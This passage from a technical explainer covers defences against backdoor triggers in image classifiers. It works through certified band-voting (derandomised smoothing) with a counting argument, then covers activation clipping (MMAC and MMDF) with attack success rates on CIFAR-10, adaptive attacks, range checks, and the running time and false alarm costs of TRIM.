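TRIM's results cover only the attacks in its tests, and a new attack might do better. A certified defence instead proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer on a particular image. Abbasi and colleagues list such certificates among the goals of backdoor defenders, and certifiable defences among the field's remaining gaps.

One certified design, derandomised smoothing, works by voting. The user's program cuts the image into overlapping vertical bands, classifies each band separately and returns the label with the most votes. A narrow patch can touch only some of the bands. If the patch is n pixels wide and each band is s pixels wide, the number of bands it can touch is at most

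k = n + s − 1

At worst, the patch moves k votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 2k. If the lead is greater than 2k, no patch of that width can change the result.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so starting a four-pixel-wide band at every column, with bands at the right edge continuing on the left, gives 32 votes. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight bands, so it can change at most eight votes. If "ship" leads "plane" by 26 votes to 3, the worst possible patch still leaves "ship" ahead by 18 to 11. If the vote is 20 to 9, the patch could reverse it to 12 to 17, so the program can't give a guarantee for that image.

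The guarantee depends on the assumed width of the patch. In this example, a patch 13 pixels wide could touch 16 bands, and the required lead would be more than 32 votes, which is impossible. The patch's height doesn't matter, because the bands run from top to bottom.

The counting argument also holds for a backdoored classifier. Bands that don't contain the trigger produce the same votes as they would without it, however strongly the classifier responds to the trigger in other bands. A patch with pixel values of 2000 can therefore change no more votes than a patch of ordinary colours the same size. This is true only if the program processes each band independently. If it first divided the whole image by its brightest pixel, one value of 2000 would darken every band.

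The certificate proves only that a small patch didn't change the label. The label may still be wrong, and whoever planted the backdoor can use a trigger wider than the assumed limit or spread across the image. The user also has to run the voting program, because a supplier could build a backdoor into it. An ordinary classifier may perform poorly on narrow bands, so the user would probably need a model trained for them. Each image in this example requires 32 classifications instead of one.

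### Limiting signals inside the network

Activation clipping limits the outputs of units inside the network instead of the image's pixel values. Many networks use units that output 0 for negative inputs but have no upper limit. Backdoor training often makes a trigger produce much larger outputs than ordinary images do, so a small patch can outweigh the rest of the image.

*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) limits each signal h to a maximum z:

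limited signal = min(h, z)

Suppose a unit's output reaches 3 on clean images and 40 when a trigger is present, and half of that output is added to the score of the attacker's label. The correct label would otherwise lead by 8, so the 20 points added by the trigger make the attacker's label win by 12. Limiting the unit's output to 4 reduces the added points to 2, and the correct label wins by 6.

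The method, called MMAC, adjusts the limits to keep the network's scores on a small set of clean images close to their original values. At the same time, it searches for inputs that make the network extremely confident in any label and lowers the limits to reduce that confidence. The weights don't change, and the user doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor or which label it targets.

An extension called MMDF runs both the original and the limited network on each image. If the limits sharply reduce the winning label's lead, MMDF treats the image as triggered. It can then reject the image or return the limited network's best alternative label. These are the average attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

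| Trigger | No protection | MMAC | MMDF | Correct label recovered by MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 86.0% |
| The same patch, partly transparent | 95.1% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 86.9% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 96.3% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 85.0% |
| Different trigger for each image | 94.3% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 80.8% |
| Patch planted without false labels | 94.1% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
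| Faint checkerboard over the whole image | 99.3% | 26.2% | 0.5% | 67.4% |

The opaque patches were the easiest triggers to distinguish from clean images. The faint checkerboard raised the internal signals only slightly, so the limits alone often failed to stop it. Restricting a trigger to a small, visible patch therefore makes it easier to stop with these limits, and easier for Neural Cleanse to find.

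An attacker who knows the method can train the model so that the trigger's signals stay below the limits. Under the strongest version of this attack, the backdoor succeeded 53.1% of the time against MMAC but 2.3% against MMDF. The attack also reduced the unprotected model's clean accuracy to 77.8%, low enough to make a customer suspicious.

None of these triggers used out-of-range values, and MMAC chooses its limits using only inputs between 0 and 1. A limit would reduce the huge positive signals that a value of 2000 can produce. However, −2000 can push other units down to 0, and an upper limit can't restore the information they would have carried. MMDF would probably flag such an image because the original network's lead would be enormous, but a range check would detect such images with less computation and more certainty.

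### False alarms and running time

A range check on a 256 × 256 colour image compares 196,608 numbers with two limits, which takes about 393,000 comparisons. That is roughly 0.02% of the 1.8 billion operations that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list for one query to a fairly small network. The check raises no false alarms on correctly decoded eight-bit images. A user whose service accepts raw numbers has little reason to leave it out.

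TRIM takes much longer. An ImageNet-10 photograph has about 52 regions to examine, and one repair by Stable Diffusion takes 5.87 seconds, so repairing every region once would take about five minutes. The same paper lists a total repair time of about 7 seconds per photograph, which must come from a much faster setting if both figures are right. With the fastest components measured in the paper, 52 regions would take about 4 seconds, roughly 100 times as long as a single query to the larger network used there. Because TRIM stores its verdicts, only 28% of regions still needed repair after 1,000 photographs.

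MMAC takes about 274 seconds to prepare a CIFAR-10 model, but only once. MMDF then needs two classifications per image instead of one, which makes it far more practical than TRIM for a busy service. But it requires access to the network's internals, so a customer who can only send queries can't use it.

In TRIM's tests with more complex triggers, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.9% to 6.2%. If one image in 10,000 carried a trigger, a rate of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms for every triggered image, so an alarm would be poor grounds for accusing anyone. False alarms are more tolerable if the user just repairs flagged images and continues, though some clean images will then get the wrong label.

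MMDF has a target false alarm rate of 0.5%, but its accuracy results imply a higher rate. On CIFAR-10 models without backdoors, it reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 89.0%. Images that MMDF doesn't flag keep their original label, so it must have flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, about five times its target. The loss was larger on road-sign classifiers without backdoors, where accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.4%. According to the 2023 paper, a small set of clean images may not give an accurate threshold.

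A user can reduce the extra computation and false alarms by running the slower checks only when a wrong answer would be dangerous. For example, if a face classifier opens a door, TRIM needs to examine only the images that would open it. A false alarm then delays an authorised person by a few seconds, and people the classifier rejects need no extra check.
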